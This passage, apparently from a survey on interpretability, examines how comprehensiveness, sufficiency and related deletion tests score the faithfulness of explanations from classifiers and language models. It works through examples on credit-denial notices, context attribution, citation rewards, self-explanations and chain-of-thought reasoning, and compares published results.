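
Researchers still use planted shortcuts. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) compares how well LIME, integrated gradients and a new method based on attention heads detect shortcuts in text classifiers. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varies how often a shortcut appears in the training images to change how much the model relies on it. As the model's accuracy on clean images falls, a good explanation method should give less importance to the real content. For the paper's own method, the correlation between that accuracy and the importance given to real content was 0.85 on one data set and 0.82 on another.

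### Two explanations in opposite orders

Tests can disagree even without noise or strange behaviour by the model. Shanklin and colleagues prove this using a model with four inputs, here called A, B, C and D. They compare comprehensiveness and sufficiency with a third test, infidelity, which treats the importance numbers as predictions. If an explanation gives A an importance of 0.60, removing A should lower the model's output by 0.60. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, so lower is better.

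After dividing their numbers by 20 so that they can stand for probabilities, the model's confidence is as follows:

| Inputs present | Confidence |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.00 |
| B, C, D | 0.40 |
| A, C, D | 0.85 |
| A, B, D | 0.90 |
| A, B, C | 0.95 |
| B, C | 0.35 |
| C, D | 0.30 |
| A, D | 0.25 |
| A, B | 0.05 |

Suppose one explanation highlights B and C, and another highlights C and D. Keeping only B and C gives a confidence of 0.35, so the first explanation has a sufficiency of 0.65. Keeping only C and D gives a confidence of 0.30, so the second has a sufficiency of 0.70, which is worse. Removing B and C leaves A and D, which give a confidence of 0.25, so the first explanation has a comprehensiveness of 0.75. Removing C and D leaves A and B, which give a confidence of 0.05, so the second has a comprehensiveness of 0.95, which is better.

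A third explanation gives A, B, C and D importances of 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Each importance equals the fall in confidence when that input alone is removed, so the explanation's infidelity is 0, compared with about 0.06 and 0.07 for the other two. But its top two inputs, A and B, give it the worst sufficiency of the three explanations, 0.95, and the worst comprehensiveness, 0.70.

Adding an input never lowers this model's confidence, so the result doesn't depend on erratic behaviour. It requires interactions between the inputs, because without them comprehensiveness and sufficiency would always give the same order. The proof shows that reversals are possible, but not how common they are in real models.

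### What does a highlight claim?

According to Shanklin and colleagues, tests of faithfulness could disagree for three reasons. People might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, share a general idea but fill in its details differently, or measure the same quantity with imperfect instruments. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the second reason explains most of the disagreement. Readers can take a highlight to mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those words are enough for the prediction, which sufficiency tests. Faithfulness requires the intended claim to be true, but it doesn't determine which claim is intended.

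One paper compares eight tests by rewriting each as a combination of three choices: which altered inputs to try, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. It argues that what an explanation will be used for should determine these choices, and tries this out on credit denials.

According to the official interpretation of the American rules, the principal reasons a lender gives for a refusal must describe the factors "actually considered or scored", but lenders may choose how to select them. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values, which assign each factor a share of the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference profile. A factor's share is the average change in the score when that factor is switched from the reference value to the applicant's, taken over all the orders in which the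 factors could be switched. The refusal notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues think the setting can guide the choice of reference. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and one of its purposes is to show applicants where they fell short. Both are reasons to use a reference profile close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo method allows this, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile for every factor.

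The setting is less helpful when factors interact. In one example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to the risk score (the log-odds of default), but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

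ERASER's scores also disagree here if we apply them to the risk score, with missing factors set to their reference values. The applicant's total is 9.5 points above the reference.

| Reasons in the notice | Sum of Shapley values | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Missed payments, credit use | 5.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |

The notice that mentions credit use does better on comprehensiveness, while the other does better on sufficiency and Shapley values. An applicant who wants to know what to correct has reason to prefer comprehensiveness, but that isn't a general rule. If a penalty applied when either of two factors was bad, and both were, correcting only one would change nothing, so a test that corrects one factor at a time would attribute the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice counts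 against the Shapley ranking here, but they don't offer a rule to replace it.

### Or are some tests just poor?

A simpler explanation is that some tests measure faithfulness badly. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular tests correlated only weakly with one another, and the method that scored highest on one test often scored lowest on another. Some results also depended strongly on settings whose effects the tests' inventors had not documented. Researchers report similar disagreements for networks that process graphs. Deletion scores are also easy to inflate, which is another reason to doubt the tests.

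Shanklin and colleagues reply that their rewritten versions reproduce each original test exactly, so the tests must measure different quantities rather than one quantity with different errors. This does not fully answer the objection, because any formula measures its own quantity exactly, and that quantity can still be a poor guide to what a model relied on. For example, a test can determine exactly whether deleting the top word changes the decision, but the decision usually stays the same for both good and bad explanations. Shanklin and colleagues also accept that some choices, such as what to put in place of a removed word, may be a source of measurement error in some settings.

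The two accounts probably explain different cases. The disagreement in the four-input example cannot come from measurement error, because every number in it is exact. Differences in purpose do not easily explain the planted-word results, because the question there is always which words determined the answer, and comprehensiveness and sensitivity each seem to give wrong results on one kind of model.

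If the tests are noisy measures of the same thing, it makes sense to combine them, as Manna and Sett do with their rankings, but if they test different claims, a combined score can hide the result that matters to the user. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting several tests along with their disagreements, which is reasonable in either case. A lender or developer would still have to state what the explanation claims. They could then check their chosen test on a model built so that they know whether that claim is true.

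## How are the scores used when a model generates text?

A film-review classifier has two classes, so the scores naturally use its confidence in "positive". A language model that generates text picks each token of its answer from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so researchers have to choose which output to measure. Some use the probability of the answer the model gave, some compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and some have the model generate a new text and compare its content with that of the old one. Deleting the passage the model was given may also change little because the model learned the answer in training, a problem that classifiers rarely have.

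### A worked example

In an invented example, a model reads "The Harbour Museum has two floors. It opened in 1987. Entry is free on Sundays." Asked when the museum opened, it answers "1987", which it generates as two tokens, "19" and "87". The probability of the answer is the probability of "19" multiplied by the probability of "87" given "19".

| Context | "19" | "87" after "19" | Whole answer | Natural logarithm |
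|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three sentences | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| Without "It opened in 1987" | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| Only "It opened in 1987" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.33 |

For the rationale "It opened in 1987", ERASER's formulas give a comprehensiveness of 0.80 and a sufficiency of 0.09. Using the logarithms of the probabilities instead gives about 4.4 and 0.12. Logarithms are more practical for long answers. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.90, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003, and no deletion could lower that noticeably, but its logarithm is −10.5 and can still fall a long way.

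With log-probabilities, the scores have no upper limit. A fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 counts as much as one from 0.81 to 0.0081, even though the model was already unlikely to give the first answer. Longer answers also tend to get larger scores, because the falls for all tokens are added together. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for length but can hide a large fall for the one token that matters. In a 20-token sentence where only the date depends on the context, a fall of 4.4 for the date becomes an average of 0.22 per token.

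### Scoring a fixed answer

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, score everything the model wrote, including its reasoning. If x is the prompt and y the stored response, the score is

F(x; y) = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

where y₍<t₎ is the part of the response before token t. They replace the context tokens with the marker that normally ends a text, recompute F for the same response, and divide the difference among the tokens. Positive shares support the response and negative ones oppose it. Ordinary gradients cannot generally account for a change this large, so DeltaTrace uses the average slope between the two runs at each operation in the network, which makes the shares add up to the measured difference.

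Keeping the response fixed has a drawback when the response repeats itself. If the reasoning already contains "1987", the model can copy the date from there into the final answer, so the second "1987" stays probable even without the source sentence. Scoring only the final answer could then make the sentence look unimportant. Scoring the full response at least includes the first mention.

Liang and colleagues tested seven attribution methods with the model Qwen3-8B on 1,243 retrieval and reasoning problems. Their main deletion score is RISE, for which lower is better, unlike comprehensiveness. DeltaTrace had the best score on 10 of 13 tasks. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts, it scored 0.028, compared with 0.033 for FlashTrace, the closest competitor. FlashTrace scored best on the other three tasks, in which the model has to look up several keys hidden among distracting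 text, even though DeltaTrace found more of the sentences known to contain the answers.

### When the model already knows the answer

Suppose the museum were the Louvre, and the model had learned its opening date in training. Deleting the sentence with the date might lower the answer's probability only from 0.81 to 0.70, a comprehensiveness of 0.15 when measured as the drop in log probability. Keeping only "Entry is free on Sundays" might leave the probability at 0.68, a sufficiency of 0.17. The scores would then make the sentence with the date look unnecessary and an irrelevant sentence look almost sufficient. This is the problem of repeated evidence again, but the second copy is in the model's parameters, so editing the prompt can't remove it.

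One way to tell whether a model took its answer from a passage is to give it a false passage. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) first asked the model each question without any context, then kept only the questions where the passage contradicts the model's own answer. For example, one passage places the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", the answer must have come from the passage.

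They calculated both scores from the logarithm of the answer's probability:

comprehensiveness = 1/|K| × Σ [log p(a | x) − log p(a | x without the top k)]

sufficiency = 1/|K| × Σ [log p(a | x) − log p(a | only the top k)]

Here a is the answer, and K is the set of cut-offs. K was the top one to five tokens for short passages and the top 1% to 5% of tokens for long ones. As in ERASER, a higher comprehensiveness score and a lower sufficiency score indicate a more faithful explanation.

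The four methods were attention, integrated gradients, feature ablation (replacing one token at a time with a blank) and MechLight, which the researchers developed. Attention heads are the units that compute attention weights. MechLight finds the head that most favours the given answer over its rival and uses that head's weights as the explanation. The table ranks the methods from 1 (best) for Qwen2.5-7B with a single contradicting passage.

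| Method | World Capital: comprehensiveness | World Capital: sufficiency | Fakepedia: comprehensiveness | Fakepedia: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Feature ablation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| MechLight | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

On World Capital, attention ranks best on one score and worst on the other, while integrated gradients rank the opposite way. On Fakepedia, which has much longer passages, MechLight has the worst comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency. The ranks are safer to use than the published values, which run from about 100 to 2,500. Under the printed formula, attention's comprehensiveness of 849 on Fakepedia would mean the answer's probability fell by a factor of e⁸⁴⁹, which is implausible for a short answer. The values also roughly double when the context doubles in length, so they may include a sum over the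 input that the formula omits.

Sun and colleagues could also check the explanations directly because they knew the source of each answer. They tested five models on four data sets and recorded where each method ranked the answer word in the passage, scoring 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on. With one contradicting passage, the median was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for feature ablation, while attention averaged 0.147. Attention had the best comprehensiveness for Qwen on both data sets, but it was the worst at identifying the word the model had copied.

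Another check tested whether the five highest importance values show if the model used the passage or its memory. Feature ablation removed about 20% of the uncertainty about which it used, MechLight 17%, and the other two methods about 9%. Sun concludes in a later thesis that highlights can do well on faithfulness scores and still be poor indicators of how a model used its context.

The comparison somewhat favours MechLight, which is given both candidate answers, while the other methods are given only the one the model chose. A faithful explanation could also rank a word other than the answer first, since a model that copies "Ankara" must also identify that the passage is about Newport County. The methods explained only the first token of each answer. In the museum example, that would be "19", whose probability falls only from 0.90 to 0.50 when the sentence is removed.

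### Comparing all possible next tokens

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, found that the probability of one particular token is too sensitive to serve as the output. With so many alternatives, it often dropped almost to zero whatever they altered, which left little difference between good and bad explanations. They therefore compare the whole list of next-token probabilities before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance:

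H(P, P′) = (1/√2) × √( Σ (√pᵢ − √pᵢ′)² )

where pᵢ and pᵢ′ are the probabilities of vocabulary item i on the original and the altered input. The distance is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. With a vocabulary of two words, a change from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.60 and 0.40 is a distance of 0.26. A change to 0.99 and 0.01 is a distance of 0.16, even though the model has become more certain of the same word. ERASER's sufficiency would reward that change with a negative score, whereas the Hellinger version penalises it.

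Zhao and Shan combine the distance with soft deletion, which blanks part of every token's embedding according to its importance. If H₀ is the distance when all embeddings are blank, the scores are

soft comprehensiveness = H(after softly removing the important tokens) / H₀

soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H(after softly keeping them)) / H₀

Higher scores are better for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, whereas in ERASER a lower sufficiency score is better. Comprehensiveness can exceed 1 because a damaged text sometimes changes the predictions more than a blank one does. For longer outputs, the scores are calculated at every fifth token and averaged.

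ReAGent, also an attribution method, repeatedly replaces a random 30% of the input tokens with substitutes predicted by RoBERTa and attributes any fall in the next word's probability to the replaced tokens. Zhao and Shan compared it with seven other methods on six GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The models completed sentences with a hidden clue (LongRA), answered "why" questions about short stories (TellMeWhy), and continued Wikipedia biographies (WikiBio). Each result is the logarithm of the ratio between a method's score and the random score, so 0 means no better than random.

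| Method | TellMeWhy: comprehensiveness | TellMeWhy: sufficiency | WikiBio: comprehensiveness | WikiBio: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 4.50 | 1.02 | 1.98 | 1.09 |
| Attention | 2.16 | −0.30 | 1.18 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 0.05 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| LIME | 0.25 | −0.09 | 1.91 | 0.46 |

On TellMeWhy, attention ranked second of the eight methods on comprehensiveness and last on sufficiency, below random. ReAGent had the best scores on both measures for all three data sets, but the size of its lead is hard to interpret. Its comprehensiveness on LongRA was 5.40, which would be about 220 times the random score if the logarithm is natural. A ratio that large suggests that the random score was close to zero.

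ReAGent did worse in later comparisons. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, it had the worst RISE of the seven methods on all four tasks that required tracking the values of variables. Huang and Chan then tested it with their controlled soft scores, which make every method keep the same expected share of the text. Averaged over five data sets, ReAGent had the worst sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, excluding the random baseline, and its comprehensiveness was within 0.02 of that baseline. However, they ran it with at most 32 replacement steps, while Zhao and Shan had allowed 1,000 or more, so they tested a version that used less computation.

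Comprehensiveness and sufficiency still disagreed when the controlled scores were used. These are the results for Mistral on WikiBio, where higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 0.765 | 0.456 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.645 | 0.541 |
| Attention | 0.633 | 0.520 |
| Random | 0.615 | 0.412 |
| ReAGent | 0.604 | 0.476 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.578 | 0.537 |
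| Gradient | 0.481 | 0.573 |

Value zeroing, which blanks one token's internal representation at a time, ranks first on comprehensiveness and last among the non-random methods on sufficiency. Plain gradients do the opposite, scoring well below random values on comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan suggest that some methods pick out a few important words precisely while others cover the evidence more broadly. That may be right, but it does not explain why random values score so much higher than gradients on comprehensiveness.

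Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention and had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. Its lead on Llama depends on BoolQ, where scores of about 1.6 to 2.4 dominated the average. Over the other four data sets, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.550, behind value zeroing (0.568), attention (0.567) and DeepLift (0.552).

They also repeated the test with the attention weights frozen at their values for the original text. Damaging the input normally shifts the model's attention, so the ordinary test measures the effects of that shift as well as the loss of a word's content. With frozen weights, value zeroing had the best average comprehensiveness on Llama, at 0.532, and Grad-ELLM fell to 0.500. Which method looks more faithful therefore depends partly on whether the attention weights are frozen.

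### Writing the text again

A company's interface may return only text, without probabilities. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, therefore let the model write a new text from the altered prompt and check how much of a chosen sentence from the original response survives. If F measures how well the new text preserves that sentence, they calculate

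S = F(text written from the selected prompt sentences only)

C = F(text written from the remaining prompt sentences)

gap = S − C

S is called sufficiency and C is called comprehensiveness, but a good selection has a high S and a low C, while in ERASER it has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Subtracting S or C from F for the full prompt gives the ERASER score of the same name. The gap, S minus C, needs no conversion because it equals ERASER's comprehensiveness minus its sufficiency.

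Their preferred F uses a classifier that judges whether one text entails or contradicts another:

F = e^(z_entail) / (e^(z_entail) + e^(z_contradict))

where the z values are the classifier's scores for the two verdicts. Another version writes no new text. It measures the log-probability of the original sentence and rescales it so that an empty prompt scores 0 and the full prompt scores 1. In that version, subtracting S and C from 1 gives ERASER's directions.

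For the test, Rezaee and colleagues turned the fact boxes of Wikipedia biographies into lists of short sentences and had the models write biographies from these lists. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the log-probability scores converted.

| Who or what selects the sentences | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower) | Gap: log-probability | Gap: entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
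| String matching | 0.803 | 0.078 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.591 | 0.170 | 0.421 | 0.131 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.480 | 0.335 | 0.145 | 0.120 |
| ESCI | 0.466 | 0.342 | 0.124 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.400 | 0.580 | −0.180 | −0.244 |

String matching picks the facts whose wording resembles the chosen sentence. It easily scores best on log-probability, because the words of the sentence become likely when the prompt contains them. When the model may express the same fact in other words, most of that advantage disappears.

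ESCI, the researchers' own method, is a small network trained on 20,000 of the model's responses. After training, it needs no further queries to the model, whereas LIME used 1,000 for every prompt. On entailment, ESCI performs nearly as well as LIME and Gemini.

The two scores also rank the selections differently here. Under entailment, LIME's selections preserved the most when kept (S = 0.659). Selections made by another language model, Gemma-2-9B, had the largest effect when removed (C = 0.422), but they preserved less when kept (S = 0.506) than any others except the random selection.

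Methods may select as many sentences as they like, and selecting the entire prompt would usually give the best possible gap. ERASER avoids this problem by fixing the number of tokens. The random baseline's gap of −0.244 suggests that it picked far fewer than half the sentences on average, since picking half would make the kept and removed sentences equally informative and the gap about 0. Beating this baseline is therefore easier than it looks.

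The values of C are also hard to interpret. They stayed above 0.4 for every method, which Rezaee and colleagues attribute to the model filling in facts from memory. The formula may also keep them high, because it ignores the classifier's "neutral" output. A new biography that omits a fact neither entails nor contradicts it, so it may score around 0.5 even though the fact is gone.

### Testing citations and retrieved passages

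Many assistants search for documents, answer from them and cite their sources. A reader can check whether a cited passage supports the answer, but the model may have answered from memory and added a suitable citation. Whether the model used the passage is a question of faithfulness. *TokenShapley* (2025) examines this at the token level, by estimating which tokens in the context drive each token of the response.

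ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the comprehensiveness test to sentences. It masks sentences of the context and measures how much the likelihood of the answer falls. Like LIME, it fits a simple surrogate model to the results.

SelfCite, by Chuang and colleagues, uses both tests as a reward for training a model to cite. If C is the context, E the cited sentences and y the answer, the reward is

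[log p(y | C) − log p(y | C \ E)] + [log p(y | E) − log p(y | C)] = log p(y | E) − log p(y | C \ E)

The first bracket is comprehensiveness, and the second is sufficiency with its sign reversed. In the museum example, citing "It opened in 1987" scores log 0.72 − log 0.01, or about 4.3. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.012 given only "Entry is free on Sundays", and 0.80 when that sentence is removed. Citing that sentence then scores about −4.2.

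The reward needs a limit on citation length. If the answer has a probability of 0.009 without any context, citing all three sentences earns log 0.81 − log 0.009, or 4.5, which is more than citing only the right one earns. The model that computes the probabilities should also stay fixed during training, because training could otherwise raise the reward by changing how the model responds to fragments, as Hsia and colleagues' wrapper does. If the model already gives the correct date a high probability without the context, the right citation earns almost nothing. That fairly reflects what the model used, but a reader who wants to verify the answer would still need the citation.

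Retrieved documents often repeat one another, so removing one piece at a time can make every copy of the evidence look unimportant. Shapley values, which *TokenShapley* uses, handle this better, but the number of combinations of missing pieces doubles with each additional piece. Removing each of n pieces separately takes only n + 1 runs, including one with the full context. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates all n of these effects to within an error ε, using a number of runs that grows as √(log(1/ε))/ε and does not depend on n. This guarantee requires the model to have a property called stability, and the algorithm doesn't solve the problem of repeated passages.

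A passage's position in the prompt can also affect how an explanation ranks it. Sun and colleagues gave models two passages with different false answers and checked which passage each explanation ranked higher. With long passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, nearer the question, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. Swapping the passages did not remove the bias. A citation tool built on any of these methods could therefore cite a source because of its position, even when the model had copied the answer from another source.

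## Can the scores test explanations written in words?

ERASER's two scores work only for a rationale that is part of the input. A chatbot that calls a film review positive might instead explain that the reviewer admires the acting more than the plot. That explanation might share no words with the review, so it isn't obvious which words to delete from the review to test it.

In later tests, researchers have deleted the words that a model lists as important when asked, the parts of the input that influenced a written explanation, or the steps of reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

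### Asking the model for its important words

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues gave ChatGPT 100 sentences from film reviews. They asked it to classify the sentiment of each sentence, state its confidence from 0 to 1, and rate the importance of every word from −1 to 1. They then deleted words in order of importance and asked again. They tried two prompts, one with the ratings before the answer and one with the answer first.

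| Source of the ranking | Ratings first: comprehensiveness | Ratings first: sufficiency | Answer first: comprehensiveness | Answer first: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's own ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

ChatGPT's ratings did about as well as LIME, which needed an average of 183 extra queries per sentence. But the test may have been too coarse to detect a difference. ChatGPT wrote its confidence as a number in its text, usually a round one. When it gave the ratings first, deleting a single word left that number unchanged for 82.6% of words. Removing "greatest", "ever" and two other words from one positive sentence left "One of the, movies", but the confidence fell only from 0.90 to 0.80. The three rankings also got similar scores despite differing greatly from one another, and the comparison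 has no random baseline. Asking for ratings also lowered accuracy, to 85% or 88% from 92% without them.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, avoided the confidence problem by using only the model's answers. They asked a model to list the words whose removal would make a text's sentiment impossible to determine, and replaced those words with a marker for redacted text. They then gave the redacted text to the same model in a new conversation, so that it could not see its earlier answer. The model was allowed to answer "unknown", and the list passed if the model could no longer classify the text. This amounts to a pass-or-fail version of comprehensiveness, with no counterpart to sufficiency.

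Madsen and colleagues also had models redact the text themselves, or edit it to reverse the answer. Of the three kinds of explanation, word lists were the most faithful on film reviews for Mistral, self-redacted texts for Falcon 40B, and edited texts for Llama 2. The largest Llama 2 model's word lists were faithful on only two of four tasks. They conclude that people should not trust such explanations in general. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that edited texts can be highly faithful, but it recommends checking each one.

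A model could pass the redaction test by listing every word, although Madsen and colleagues did not see this in practice. It could also pass by answering "unknown" whenever a text has many gaps. Redacting the same number of random words would show whether it does this.

*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) went back to measuring probabilities, using Mistral and Llama 3. Masking the words that the models named reduced the margin by which the models favored the correct answer at least as much as masking the words that people had marked, especially over the first 10% of tokens. Both kinds of list also did better than layer-wise relevance propagation, but that comparison was uneven because the lists came without an order, and the researchers ranked the words by how much masking them affected the model, which is also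 what the test measures.

Training can improve the lists. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used an attribution method to pick one important word per text, then trained models to name that word. Faithfulness generally improved across classification tasks and styles of explanation. But because the attribution method supplied the "correct" words, any mistakes it made would become part of the training data.

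All these experiments test only the listed words, not any sentence that comes with the list. A model could correctly name "superb" and still give a false account of how it weighed that word against "thin".

### Tracing a sentence back to the input

Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, defined versions of both scores for whole sentences. The models in this study answer a question about a picture and then write an explanation. For a picture of people on a tennis court, for instance, a model answers "tennis" and explains that they are holding tennis rackets. The method works as follows:

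1. Use integrated gradients to measure how much each part of the picture and each word of the question contributed to each token of the explanation, and add up the contributions over all the tokens.
2. Take the top-ranked inputs at each of ERASER's five cut-offs.
3. Remove them, or keep only them, and measure the model's confidence in its answer.

Ambsdorf calls the average falls in confidence NLE-comprehensiveness and NLE-sufficiency (NLE is short for natural language explanation). They are ERASER's AOPC scores for the answer, except that the rationale consists of the inputs that most influenced the explanation. Suppose the rackets most influenced the explanation, but blanking them lowers the confidence in "tennis" only from 0.90 to 0.85 because the net is still visible. Comprehensiveness at that cut-off is then 0.05, which suggests the model's answer depended mostly on something the explanation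 leaves out.

Ambsdorf tested the scores on e-UG, a system in which one network answers and a second writes the explanation. The second network normally receives the question, the answer, and internal features from the first. Without those features, it has no information about the picture or how the first network reached its answer, so its explanations should be the least faithful. The table shows the scores for deleting words from the question (VQA-X) or from the statement that the model compares with the picture (e-SNLI-VE).

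| What the writing network receives | VQA-X: comprehensiveness | VQA-X: sufficiency | e-SNLI-VE: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI-VE: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, text and answer | 0.608 | 0.221 | 0.461 | 0.184 |
| Features only | 0.547 | 0.200 | 0.386 | 0.166 |
| Text and answer only | 0.600 | 0.129 | 0.395 | 0.097 |

The network without the features had the best sufficiency on both data sets, but its explanations could be nonsense. One picture showed a person on horseback, and the statement was "A person is at a diner, ordering an omelette." The network correctly called this a contradiction, but its explanation was that nobody can be at a diner and a restaurant at the same time.

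Such an explanation can score well because the scores depend on which inputs influenced the sentence, regardless of what the sentence means. The word "diner" may have influenced both the answer and the explanation. The method therefore tests the link between the sentence and the input, and its accuracy is limited by how well integrated gradients can trace that link. The link is also weak for words that come from the network's stored knowledge. One explanation mentioned snow because the picture showed a snowboarder, although the snow in the picture had no noticeable influence on the explanation.

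Ambsdorf also compared the importance values for the answer directly with those for the explanation. This measure put the three versions in the expected order for the text in e-SNLI-VE, with a similarity of 0.646 for features only, 0.524 for the full system and 0.450 without features, but it did not do so on VQA-X. The measure was almost uncorrelated with the two deletion scores, and Ambsdorf concluded that their usefulness was still unclear.

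Other tests do consider the explanation's content. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) identifies the concepts in a question that most affect a model's answer and checks whether the explanation mentions them. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* applies a related test to 75 models and finds that larger and more capable ones are consistently more faithful. An explanation can still mention the right factor but describe its role wrongly.

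### Deleting steps of the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text becomes part of the input for the answer, so researchers can test the effect of deleting some of it. Basu and Chakraborty did this with 16 models on up to six tasks in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). Their necessity score is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Their sufficiency score is the share of sentences that produce the original answer when shown alone. They want sufficiency to be low, because a chain of reasoning should need more than one step. Low sufficiency is also good in ERASER, but there it means that the rationale alone is enough.

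| Model | Sentiment: necessity | Sentiment: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models' reasoning is decorative and that only models trained to reason by reinforcement learning use it. But low necessity can also come from repetition. For a review that read "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five steps and stated in nearly all of them that the review was negative, so deleting any one of them left the others. DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning as a whole clearly mattered on mathematics, where it raised accuracy by 55 percentage points, yet deleting a step changed only 3.6% of the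 model's answers.

Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model had k independent routes to its answer, deleting a step could change the answer at most 1/k of the time, so GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would imply an implausible 1,000 routes. But under that limit, 1,000 is the maximum number of routes, not the minimum, and two complete routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero. Their own experiment with artificial reviews also suggests that repetition matters. Claude Opus had a necessity of 3% when a review contained one clear cue, but 35% when the cues conflicted, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story.

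The high scores are doubtful too. The sentiment task has two classes, so random guesses would match the original answer about half the time. But o4-mini's sufficiency was 1.6%, so it must have either reversed its answer almost every time or given no usable answer. The second seems more likely, and if so, the necessity test might have counted missing answers as changed ones.

Cutting the reasoning off at some point also removes all later repetitions. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2023 finding by Lanham and colleagues that models can commit to an answer before their reasoning ends.

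Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, removed all of a model's written reasoning by blocking the answer's attention to it, and measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers shifted. This resembles comprehensiveness, with the reasoning as the rationale. They compared two models on hard science questions with an added hint, using only cases where the hint had changed the answer. According to four language models used as judges, Qwen3-8B's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%. The removal test ranked the two models in the opposite order.

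Jia and colleagues consider the removal test unreliable on its own and prefer measures based on gradients, which agreed with the judges. But the removal test and the judges may disagree because they assess different things. The hint stays in the prompt after the reasoning is removed, so a model that openly follows the hint can still do so. Its reasoning would then be an accurate report of the hint's influence, even though the model didn't need that reasoning to reach its answer.

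Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure both what the model depends on and what the text presents as support. For each step, they identify the smallest set of earlier steps that justifies it. They then compare the step's probability given all earlier steps with its probability given only that set:

hidden dependence = log p(step | question, all earlier steps) − log p(step | question, supporting steps)

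This measure is ERASER's sufficiency in logarithmic form, with the supporting steps as the rationale. Suppose a step has a probability of 0.90 given all earlier steps, 0.80 given only the supporting ones, and 0.20 given only the question. The hidden dependence is log(0.90/0.80), or 0.12, and the total dependence is log(0.90/0.20), or 1.50, so about 8% of the model's dependence on earlier steps is hidden. The measure responded as intended when Liu and colleagues introduced hidden dependence. Models with more hidden dependence in their answers were also less certain of them, but hidden dependence was not consistently related to whether the answers were correct.

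These studies test how much a model depends on its own text. A model can depend on every step it writes even if the text omits what led to the first step. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) addresses a different part of the problem by removing or keeping internal features that the answer and the reasoning share.

### Are deletion tests suitable at all?

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that deletion tests do not suit the explanations language models give of themselves. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a missing comma can change an answer. A model may also ignore the input and answer from stored knowledge, or refuse to answer a damaged text. Some models still predict a sentiment after every word that expresses sentiment has been deleted.

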